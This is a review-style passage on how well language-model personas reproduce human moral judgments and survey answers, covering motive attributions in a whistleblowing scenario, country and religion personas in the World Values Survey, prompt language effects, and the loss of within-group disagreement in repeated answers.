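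### The same verdict with different motives

A model can also match people's judgments of whether someone behaved well but attribute different motives to that person. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tests this with a whistleblowing scenario. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or a national newspaper.

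Respondents rated Dr Bauer's character and possible motives (duty, helping others, self-interest and wanting to harm others) on a scale from 1 to 6. The human ratings came from two German samples of 125 and 742 people. Five models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b) answered as Germans whose age, gender and student status roughly matched each sample. Every model produced 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story.

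In the smaller sample's version, the models' average character ratings for Dr Bauer's four choices correlated with people's at 0.90 or higher, but each correlation compares only four pairs of averages. Llama reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08, while people rated them 2.70 and 3.38.

The motives differed much more. The table shows how the average rating changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud, by any route, instead of keeping quiet.

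| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Harming others | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

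People thought a whistleblower was dutiful but no more eager to help others than someone who kept quiet, and somewhat more likely to want to hurt someone. All five models rated the whistleblower as more eager to help. When Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, people in the smaller sample rated the desire to harm at 3.68 on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-4o. In four of the models, higher ratings of the desire to harm were also less closely related to lower ratings of Dr Bauer's character than they were among people. Character ratings alone would not have shown these differences.

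The personas made little difference to the models' motive ratings. An age gap of 15.7 years (the difference between the average ages of the two human samples) changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. Student status changed them by at most 0.18, and gender also had little effect. One reason is that many ratings were already at the limit of the scale. For example, when Dr Bauer reported internally or to the authorities, every simulated respondent from Gemini gave duty the maximum rating, regardless of age or gender.

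These small persona effects don't prove that the models got the groups wrong. The public data don't include each participant's age, gender or student status, so nobody can check whether these attributes mattered among the people who took part. The larger, older sample rated duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller one, while the models' simulations of the two samples differed by 0.07 at most. But the two samples were recruited differently and given slightly different versions of the story, and either could explain the human difference. Small persona effects are an error only if real groups differ more, and in the Moral Machine data they sometimes hardly differ.

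### The whistleblower in newer models

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) repeated the whistleblowing test in October 2026 with Gemma 4 12B, an open model, and four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). The prompts again gave each simulated respondent an age, gender and student status. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four Claude models rated the desire to help 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower, and the desire to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. The mismatch in motives therefore isn't limited to older models.

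A model's internal activity might reflect the same suspicions that people form, even if its ratings don't. To test this, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events in four versions, each with a different stated motive, and trained simple classifiers called probes to recognize each motive from Gemma's internal activity. They then applied the probes just before Gemma rated Dr Bauer. They put the probe's reading and the rating on a common scale, where 0 is the average for texts that state an opposing motive and 1 is the average for texts that state the motive itself.

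| Dr Bauer reports to the hospital | Internal reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to harm others | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Wants to help others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For harm and self-interest, Gemma's ratings and the internal readings differed by no more than the margin of error, so the probes found no suspicion that was missing from Gemma's answers. For duty and helping, the ratings were well above the internal readings. Gemma seems to attribute little malice to a whistleblower, and its ratings seem to overstate the good motives it does attribute. However, the probes can detect only information in a particular, fairly simple form, and the researchers couldn't apply them to the Claude models.

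Gemma's answers often mentioned malice when the story gave the employee a reason for it, but rarely otherwise. In an earlier study with a similar story about an insurance company, 201 people explained in their own words why an employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, depending on what the employee did. At most 1% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, this rose to 55–93%.

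The demographic details again contributed little. Gemma's average readings from 200 personas were within 0.03 of those from an earlier run with 20. But neither whistleblowing study included a model without a persona, so we can't tell whether using any persona made the motive ratings more or less like people's.

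## Country and religion personas in value surveys

Unlike the whistleblowing studies, the World Values Survey publishes each participant's demographics alongside their answers. In its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, participants judged how justifiable 19 acts are, including fare-dodging, divorce, abortion, taking bribes, homosexuality, the death penalty and terrorism. They also answered questions about religion, such as how important God is in their lives and whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith.

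One country can be stricter than another on some issues and more lenient on others. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,808 Chinese respondents with 2,357 American ones, after removing each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The Chinese respondents found homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce less justifiable than the Americans did, but found corporal punishment and claiming undeserved benefits more justifiable. A Chinese persona that lowered every rating would therefore get the last two differences backwards. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average on religiosity, and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it.

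### Individual answers and overall distributions

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on 16 questions from the World Values Survey and 10 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. Most of this evidence is about attitudes in general. Only two of the World Values Survey questions are about whether something is morally justifiable (claiming undeserved benefits and dodging fares). Two more are about God and faith, and the rest cover topics such as corruption, immigration and the economy. The General Social Survey questions cover topics including abortion, the death penalty, legalizing marijuana and whether women should look after the home while men work, as well as happiness, trust and confidence in banks.

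The models gave either one answer for each simulated person or a percentage for each possible answer. The table shows how often the single answers matched the real person's, and how far the pooled answers were from the human distribution, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| | Correct single answers | Correct answers from the demographic table | Distance, single answers | Distance, requested percentages |
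|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US attitudes** | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.9% | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 58.9% | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.9% | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| **World values** | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 38.8% | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 38.8% | 0.232 | 0.130 |
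| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 38.8% | 0.293 | 0.046 |

On world values, the models' single answers were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the demographic table. Even a perfect simulation would be less accurate than the table. Suppose 40% of people with a certain profile answer 1, and six other answers get 10% each. The table always predicts 1, the most common answer, and is right 40% of the time. A simulated person who gives each answer with its true probability will match a randomly chosen real person with that profile only 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 22% of the time.

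We can estimate the chance that two people with the same profile agree in the actual survey from the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what the person answered. If the probabilities are accurate, the average Brier score is 1 minus that chance. The demographic table's percentages scored about 0.74 on world values, which puts the chance at about 26%. Sonnet and the larger Llama came close to 26%, while Haiku and the smaller Llama were well below it. On the American questions, the same calculation gives about 50%. Three of the models exceeded that, which suggests that they gave the typical answer more often than real people with those profiles do.

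A fairer comparison with the table uses the answer to which the model gave the highest percentage. On world values, this answer was right 27.7% of the time for Sonnet and 26.7% for the larger Llama, still 11 to 12 points below the table. But many of the wrong answers were close to the right one. The models' single answers were off by 1.83 to 2.05 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table. The models therefore predict individuals somewhat worse than the table does, but by less than the headline deficit suggests.

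Asking for percentages brought the overall distributions much closer to the human ones. It also made many of the smaller models' replies unusable, including 85% of the smaller Llama's on world values and 40% of Haiku's. A good overall fit doesn't show that the model got each group right, because it pools everyone's answers. If the sample had equal numbers of Swedes and Egyptians, a model could swap their answers without changing the pooled distribution.

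### How much identity explains

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers about gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the human variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation.

Larger gaps between political groups or smaller spread within them could produce these figures. For gender roles, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance is 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 in people and 1.5 to 2.2 in the models. If the models kept the human spread, their gaps would have to be 3.7 to 4.5 times as large as the human gaps. If they kept the human gaps, the standard deviation within each political group would have to be about a quarter of the human one.

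Larger gaps between political categories can't fully explain the result for banks. If the model's answers were as spread out as people's, its gaps would have to be more than 11 times as large as the real ones. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories, so a gap 11 times as wide would exceed 100 percentage points. The model's answers must therefore also be much less spread out than people's.

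The evidence is weaker for the most clearly moral American questions. Chen and colleagues treated the answers on abortion, the death penalty and marijuana as unordered, so they are left out of η² (the share of variance explained by group). They are included in Cramér's V, which exceeded the human value by a median of 0.15 for Sonnet and 0.11 for Haiku when the models gave single answers. But V comes out too high in small samples. With a yes-or-no question, seven political categories and 100 respondents, chance alone produces a V above 0.2.

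Chen and colleagues tested how the exaggeration would affect a practical decision. They calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then took the gap between the highest and lowest groups. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on US attitudes and 2.5 times on world values. Across the four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times the human gap on US attitudes and from 2.0 to 4.7 times on world values. Sonnet also ranked the wrong group highest in 50% of US comparisons and 72% of world comparisons. In 28% of the world comparisons, it showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the human gap was 10 points or less.

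The small simulated samples can inflate η², and they make these figures hard to interpret too, because the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups is especially sensitive to chance. The true gap in confidence in banks is 11 points, but a perfect simulation with about 14 people in each political category would typically show 20 to 30, so it too would seem to inflate the gap two- or threefold.

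The problem is far worse for countries, which have only one or two simulated respondents each. Unless the researchers left out countries with so few respondents, some country would nearly always score 0% and another 100%, and which country ranked highest would depend largely on luck.

Chance is unlikely to explain some of the more extreme individual results. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while the groups Sonnet simulated differed by 74, with a margin of error of about 13.

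More capable models weren't more faithful. When asked for percentages on US attitudes, Sonnet overstated identity more than Haiku did, with a median stereotyping index of 0.104 versus 0.059. Both were also sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of their answers on US attitudes, whereas rerunning the same prompt changed only 1% to 3%. On world values, reversing the order changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's.

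### Naming a country

Durmus and colleagues (2023) began comparing models with national surveys when they introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew polls. *Examining the Expression of Human Values in Persona-assigned Prompting in LLMs* (Hillenaar, 2025) describes the unprompted answers as closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and Europe. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond improved the match slightly, but according to Wedgwood and colleagues, it could also lead the model to justify its answers with stereotypes. Tao and colleagues (2024) instead told GPT models to answer as an average person from a given country. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this helped for 71% to 81% of the countries they studied.

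Wedgwood and colleagues compared these approaches on newer models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They covered 13 countries in seven languages and wrote every prompt in a language in which people in that country had taken the survey. One prompt contained only the question. The others added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer, with the country changed as needed. The score was:

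improvement = distance of the unprompted English answer from the country's answers − distance of the new answer from the country's answers

Both distances run from 0 to 1, so an improvement of 0.03 is small.

| Improvement | Local language only | User from the country | Persona from the country | Prediction about someone from the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
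| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The persona helped all four models, but prediction helped three of them more. For GPT-5.4, the persona reduced the distance from 0.344 to 0.313 (9%), and prediction reduced it by 21%. Gemini's scores are less certain because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions. Most of the missing answers were refusals, which were especially common in Arabic.

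The remaining distance can't reach zero, because the test compares a single answer from the model with the distribution of answers from a whole country, where people disagree. The experiment therefore measures whether a country prompt moves the model toward that country's typical answer, but not whether the model reproduces the disagreement within the country.

Predictions improved most on questions about religion. GPT-5.4's predictions improved by 0.187 on questions about religion and science and by 0.076 on those about morality and worldview. It broadly identified which countries are more religious. It did much worse on trust in institutions, where it missed China's unusually high trust and overstated India's. Predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. For the last three, Qwen's predictions were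 further from people's answers than its unprompted answers were.

A model whose answers start far from a country's has more room to improve, and can still end up further from that country than from one where its answers barely changed. That ranking therefore doesn't show that models represent the views of Jordanians more accurately than those of Britons.

Studies that measure the remaining error find the opposite geographic pattern. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 countries with answers from 90,802 people. It used the newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire, which replaces the fairness foundation with two others, equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to merit). According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the models were GPT-3.5,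 GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with further tests on Llama and Gemini Pro, and each estimated how the average person in a country would respond.

The estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Models tended to overestimate moral concern in countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also underestimated purity and equality in most countries. Wedgwood and colleagues used different models and questions, so GPT-5.4 may avoid some of these errors, but its large improvements on religion don't establish that it does. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but their online participants may still not be typical of their countries.

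*EvalMORAAL* (2025) reports a similar regional difference for 20 models on the 19 moral questions of the World Values Survey in 55 countries. Overall, the best models' scores correlated closely with those of survey respondents, but the correlation was weaker outside the West. However, a model could get a high overall correlation just by rating terrorism worse than divorce to the same degree in every country.

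Haslett and colleagues examined whether a persona can overcome a model's default values. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models the moral questions from the World Values Survey and the newer moral foundations questionnaire. The newest models included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The models answered with a Chinese persona, an American persona or no persona, in English and in Chinese. TheySthen compared the pattern of each model's ratings with that of each human respondent, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

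Without personas, all 20 models, including those made in China, resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, the difference in similarity was about 0.3. A persona that matched the participants' nationality raised similarity by 0.038 compared with one that didn't. Switching from an American to a Chinese persona would therefore move a model 0.038 closer to Chinese people and 0.038 further from Americans, closing about a quarter of the difference. On the moral foundations questionnaire, a matching persona raised similarity by only 0.014.

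Some of the American tilt on that questionnaire may come from the human data. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, probably because the Chinese participants agreed less with each other. Even a persona that matched the Chinese averages exactly could therefore seem slightly American. But the tilt was significantly larger in every model than in the human averages. The researchers traced it mainly to care, which both the models and the Americans rated much higher than the Chinese participants did.

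Personas also affected whether models answered. Without a persona, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused some of the World Values Survey's moral questions in all 20 attempts. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 answered these questions when given a persona. Comparing a model's answers with and without a persona can therefore leave out the most sensitive questions, such as those about abortion.

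More elaborate national personas aren't necessarily better. In a bachelor's thesis, Hillenaar gave GPT-4.1 twelve personas for each of six countries, each with an occupation, a home and a gender, and told it to live by the country's "values and culture". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the personas' average similarity to their own countries ranged from 0.450 for Armenia to 0.563 for the United States. The model without a persona scored 0.436, but it was compared with the average of all six countries, so we can't tell whether any persona brought the model closer to the country it named. Each persona answered each question once, so each country had only twelve answers per question, which give a very rough national distribution. On the question of whether a man can justifiably beat his wife, similarity ranged from 0.588 for Armenia to 0.839 for Argentina.

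### Asking in the local language

The results from Wedgwood and colleagues give little support to the idea that people's morals shape what they write enough for a question in Arabic to bring out Arabic speakers' values without a persona. Local language alone slightly improved the fit in Gemini and slightly worsened it in the other three models, while the country persona improved it in all four. Three small models built for Arabic, Russian or Hindi speakers were no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting those populations' answers.

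In the study by Haslett and colleagues, by contrast, language helped about as much as nationality. Using the participants' own language raised similarity by 0.042 on the World Values Survey, compared with 0.038 for the matching persona. The studies differ in their measures and models. Haslett and colleagues also tested only English and Chinese, which probably have the most training text, so using participants' own language may not help with other languages.

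Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested many more languages, but on only one model, GPT-4o mini. They asked moral questions in the languages that interviewers had used in each country and never named the country. The answers varied considerably between languages, yet Western and non-Western countries ended up closer together than they really are. This convergence depended on the topic:

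- On bribery, tax evasion and similar acts, the model condemned nearly everything in every language, so countries barely differed.
- On abortion, divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, its answers clustered around values typical of Western countries.
- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of some errors. Where deviations are negative, it describes the model as stricter than the population on abortion and divorce, but more lenient on suicide and the death penalty. The finding about reduced variation doesn't depend on the sign of the deviations.

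*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compares 19 models' answers to trolley problems translated into more than 100 languages with those of the Moral Machine's volunteers. Most models didn't match human preferences closely, and the match was about as good in languages with little written material as in widely written ones. The similar scores are reassuring about fairness between languages, but they could also mean that a model gives much the same answers in every language and fits every population equally poorly.

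Changing the language of a prompt can also alter moral scores in ways unrelated to that language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that Hindi prompts gave unusually high scores for sanctity, or purity, and that English prompts gave lower scores for loyalty and authority than for care. These shifts reflect the speakers' judgments only if Hindi and English speakers differ in the same way, however plausible the shifts seem. Haslett and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models scored higher on purity in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese, even though models' usual Western tilt includes low purity scores. Dolan reports that Zewail and coauthors compared model estimates with new data from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and found that the estimates of non-Western moral concern were still too low when the prompts were in the local language.

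### Named religions

There is much less evidence on personas with a named religion, and the results are discouraging. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared answers from Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B with and without a profile, and split the results by the respondents' religion. On the stricter of two similarity scores, the profile improved Llama's match with Buddhists by 0.013 but worsened its match with Hindus, Muslims and non-mainstream Christian groups by 0.007 to 0.023. The profile worsened Qwen's match with Buddhists by 0.026 but improved its match with Hindus by 0.017 and with those Christian groups by 0.014.

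The two models moved in opposite directions for every group with scores from both, as we might expect from noise. There were only 14 Hindus, 16 Muslims and 27 Buddhists. The profiles also contained other attributes, so even a clear change couldn't be attributed to religion alone. Both models are small, and Llama 2 is long obsolete.

Before testing a religious persona, it helps to know which religious groups the model already resembles without one. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared early models with US religious groups on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci was closer to Protestants (0.787) than to agnostics (0.767), but its later instruction-tuned model text-davinci-003 was closer to agnostics (0.716) than to Protestants (0.694). A Protestant persona would therefore have to offset a secular tilt in the tuned model that was absent from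 the base model. These differences are small and the models are old, but they are a reason to test religious personas separately on each model.

*Divine LLaMAs* (2024) gave models religious identities, such as "a cultural Catholic", to study which emotions they associated with each faith. According to Hillenaar's summary, the models portrayed Western religions with more complexity, reduced Eastern ones to narrow stereotypes and stigmatized Judaism and Islam. Such portrayals make the models more likely to caricature believers' moral views, but measuring this requires comparing the models' answers with those of actual believers.

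Accurate predictions for religious countries don't replace that test. GPT-5.4 could correctly predict that Jordanians consider God more important than Britons do and still fail to predict how devout and secular people within either country differ over divorce. Countries also differ in income, law and politics, so comparing a mostly Muslim country with a mostly Christian one doesn't isolate the difference between Muslims and Christians. A better test would use one country where both groups are large, such as Nigeria, and compare Muslim and Christian personas with real respondents of each faith. It would also include a persona specifying only the nationality.

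## Lost disagreement within a simulated group

Suppose we tell a model to answer as a Muslim woman from Jordan and ask it a hundred times how justifiable divorce is. All hundred replies start from the same few facts, which every woman in the group shares. Real Jordanian Muslim women disagree about divorce because of things the description omits, perhaps including how devout they are, how their marriages have gone and what their friends think. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of repeated prompting to asking one participant the same question many times.

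A hundred replies to the same prompt could represent a hundred women if the model filled in the details missing from the prompt differently each time, in realistic proportions. If 40% of the women thought divorce was never justifiable, about 40 of the replies would give that answer. In practice, instruction-tuned models tend to give nearly the same reply every time.

### Does training remove the disagreement?

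Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, attribute the loss of disagreement within simulated groups to how models are trained. Training with cross-entropy loss rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that actually comes next. They argue that this favors the most likely answer over the range of acceptable ones, which erases differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women. They expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same fault.

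However, the loss doesn't have this effect by itself. Suppose that 70% of the texts that follow a certain prompt call an act acceptable and 30% call it wrong. If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of q, its average loss is:

loss = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "acceptable" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true share, and it more than doubles when the model is almost certain of the majority answer. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would therefore keep the 70/30 split, and sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce it. But that split would reflect disagreement in the text, and the people who write most of the text about a group may not disagree in the same way as its members.

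Training on people's preferences is a more likely cause. If raters like one answer even slightly better than another, a model that only maximizes their approval will always give the preferred one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the standard penalty, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales. If "acceptable" earns a reward 2β higher than "wrong", the 70/30 split becomes about 95/5, and nothing in the training rewards the model for giving the less popular answer 30% of the time.

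In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of training a plausible but unproven cause of uniform personas. They tested no base models, because base models don't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. Anthis and colleagues suggest trying base models anyway, but cite an earlier comparison with mixed results. They also note that a base model might continue the opening of a survey as if it were a web page or the appendix of a paper, instead of answering as a respondent would.

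A temperature below 1 can narrow the answers further, and so can top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely options whose probabilities together reach a set threshold. If four answers have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, a threshold of 90% removes the last one. A view held by one person in twenty would then never appear, however many replies we collected.

The less a persona prompt specifies, the more kinds of people it could describe, and the more a perfectly fitted model's answers should vary. But if tuning has made a model give the single most typical answer to any prompt, a prompt with little detail produces one typical answer for the whole group. Most of the remaining variety then has to come from using different profiles.

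Wang and colleagues' experiment can't separate these causes, because all four models had received further training after pretraining. The team included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored as a model without alignment training, but its developer had trained it on a set of replies after removing the moralizing ones.

### Sixteen identities in free text

The experiment covered 16 identities in the United States:

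- Black, White and Asian people
- men, women and non-binary people
- Black men, Black women, White men and White women
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z
- people with impaired vision, people with ADD or ADHD, and people without disabilities

For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. In July and August 2023, the researchers gave the same questions to Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The persona prompt was "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America", and each model answered 100 times per identity and question at temperature 1.

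Unlike most research on simulated respondents, the study collected free-text answers. It included one question about what it is like to belong to the group in American society today and two about political opinions, on topics where the compared groups tend to differ. The racial groups also explained whether three messages were toxic, and the men, women and non-binary people rewrote three complaints in a positive light.

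Most of these questions didn't call for a moral judgment. The toxicity task came closest, and some of the political topics (gun regulation, immigration, criminal justice, healthcare and climate change) have a moral side. The researchers considered abortion as a topic but didn't select it for any group.

They measured diversity in four ways:

1. The share of words and word pairs in an answer that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other answers.
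2. The average distance between pairs of answers, after a program had converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The total variance of those lists.
4. How many points of a five-point scale the 100 answers covered, for example from conservative to liberal.

In all four models, the simulated answers were less diverse than those of real members on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is when others ignore your pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one, for example, used both "he" and "they".

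On the fourth measure, human participants placed their own answers on the scale, whereas GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers after seeing one example each of a 1, a 3 and a 5. Those examples may have led it to neglect 2 and 4. This can't fully explain the uniformity of the two GPT models' answers, because GPT-3.5 rated all four models' answers this way and those two models' answers were still especially uniform. The number of points covered is also a poor measure of how evenly answers are spread, since 98 answers at one point and one at each of two others would cover three points.

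The first three measures don't depend on GPT-3.5's ratings, but they pick up differences in writing style as well as opinion. People who agree still phrase their answers differently, while a chatbot tends to reuse its phrases. The human answers may also have been slightly less diverse than they should have been. One of the researchers read eight of the 32 sets of human answers to the question about life in America and judged that up to 8 in 100 had probably come from a language model.

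### Imitating outsiders

People rarely state their race or gender when they write, so a phrase such as "the Asian person" often comes from someone who isn't Asian. Wang and colleagues therefore expected a persona prompt with an identity label to produce answers closer to an outsider's imitation of the group than to a member's own. Such imitation can also make the simulated group's average wrong.

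The researchers compared each model's answers with both sets of human answers on six measures, two based on wording, two on meaning and two on the five-point scale. For the question about life in America, the six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

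The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to the outsiders' answers in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision who lamented not seeing images of crowds at the border. The researchers found no such tendency on the toxicity and rewriting tasks.

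They suggest that outsiders write most of the text about these groups, though for different reasons. White Americans seldom mention their own race because they regard it as the norm, whereas others often write about non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't examine the training data.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look. The six measures overlap, so the 27 results out of 48 aren't independent. For many identities, members and outsiders didn't differ significantly, so a model could be only slightly closer to the outsiders. On the measures based on average distance, if members' answers are more spread out than outsiders' imitations, they will also be further from the model's answers on average, even if both sets have the same center.

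Political personas may exaggerate moral differences partly because the model answers as an outsider imagining the group would. People who imagine a typical liberal or conservative exaggerate these differences too. This is still a guess, because the comparison of personas with group members and outsiders included no political or religious groups.

The researchers partly remedied the problem by replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names common in the group, such as Darnell Pierre or Imani Pierre. In all four models, this often brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of real Black men and women, with exceptions including Black men in Llama 2. The names helped less for White personas.

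The instruction changed along with the label, from "Speak from the perspective of" to "Speak exactly like you are", so the names may not be the only cause of the improvement. In a separate check, this change of wording made little difference in three of the models but affected GPT-3.5. The test of names also measured only whether the models' answers moved closer to those of group members, so a hundred replies generated with the name Darnell Pierre could still be nearly identical.

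### Repeated answers to moral questions

Early tests with moral questions found the same uniformity. Abdurahman and colleagues reported that simple prompts failed to capture the variation in people's moral responses. According to *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* (Almeida and coauthors, 2024) also found that repeated answers were much less diverse than human judgments. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran GPT-3.5 on studies from a large replication project in psychology and observed what Anthis and colleagues call a "correct answer" effect, in which repeated trials tend to produce a single response.

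These results are now mainly historical, but Dillion and colleagues found that the problem persisted in GPT-5 (the August 2025 chat version). They had 727 Americans rate 144 moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Four models rated each scenario 500 times at temperature 1, without a persona. The researchers also asked the models to estimate either the percentage of people who would choose each rating or the average and standard deviation. The table shows the share of answers that would have to move to another rating to match the human distribution.

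| | Repeated answers | Estimated percentages | Estimated average and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Repeated answers fitted worst in every model, even though the models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 to 0.97. The earth mover's distance gives a better idea of how bad the fit was. Human ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a model that always gave the exact human average would be about 1.1 points away from them. GPT-5's repeated answers were 1.10 points away and the other models' were 1.16 to 1.43 points away, so 500 repetitions fitted no better than repeating that average would have. Some of the distance comes from errors in the models' averages, so it doesn't measure the lost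 spread alone.

The comparison is somewhat biased against repeated answers, because their prompt asked for the model's own rating while the other prompts asked about human participants. The second dataset, 36 questions about family values and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries, avoids this problem because the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. GPT-4.1's repeated answers still had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.13 for its estimated percentages.

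Llama 3.3 70B also answered these questions with persona prompts that gave the age, sex, country, education, employment and religion of 16,000 real participants, and whether they lived in a city. The error was 0.55 for repeated answers, 0.37 for personas and 0.24 for estimated percentages. Personas achieved more than half of the improvement that came from asking for percentages. However, some of the variation in their answers came from differences between countries and religions, so the result doesn't show that simulated people with the same profile disagreed enough.

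The models could also partly predict which scenarios divide people. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the actual values at 0.53, which is useful but far from precise. A model can therefore identify a controversial question fairly well and still answer it the same way almost every time.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether much fuller personas would restore the disagreement. They built 1,144 fictional people from 26 attributes, including politics, hobbies and appearance, and had eight models judge the 131 evenly disputed Reddit posts from *Synthetic Socratic Debates*. To measure how many of the five ratings the personas effectively used, the researchers calculated:

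effective number of answers = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

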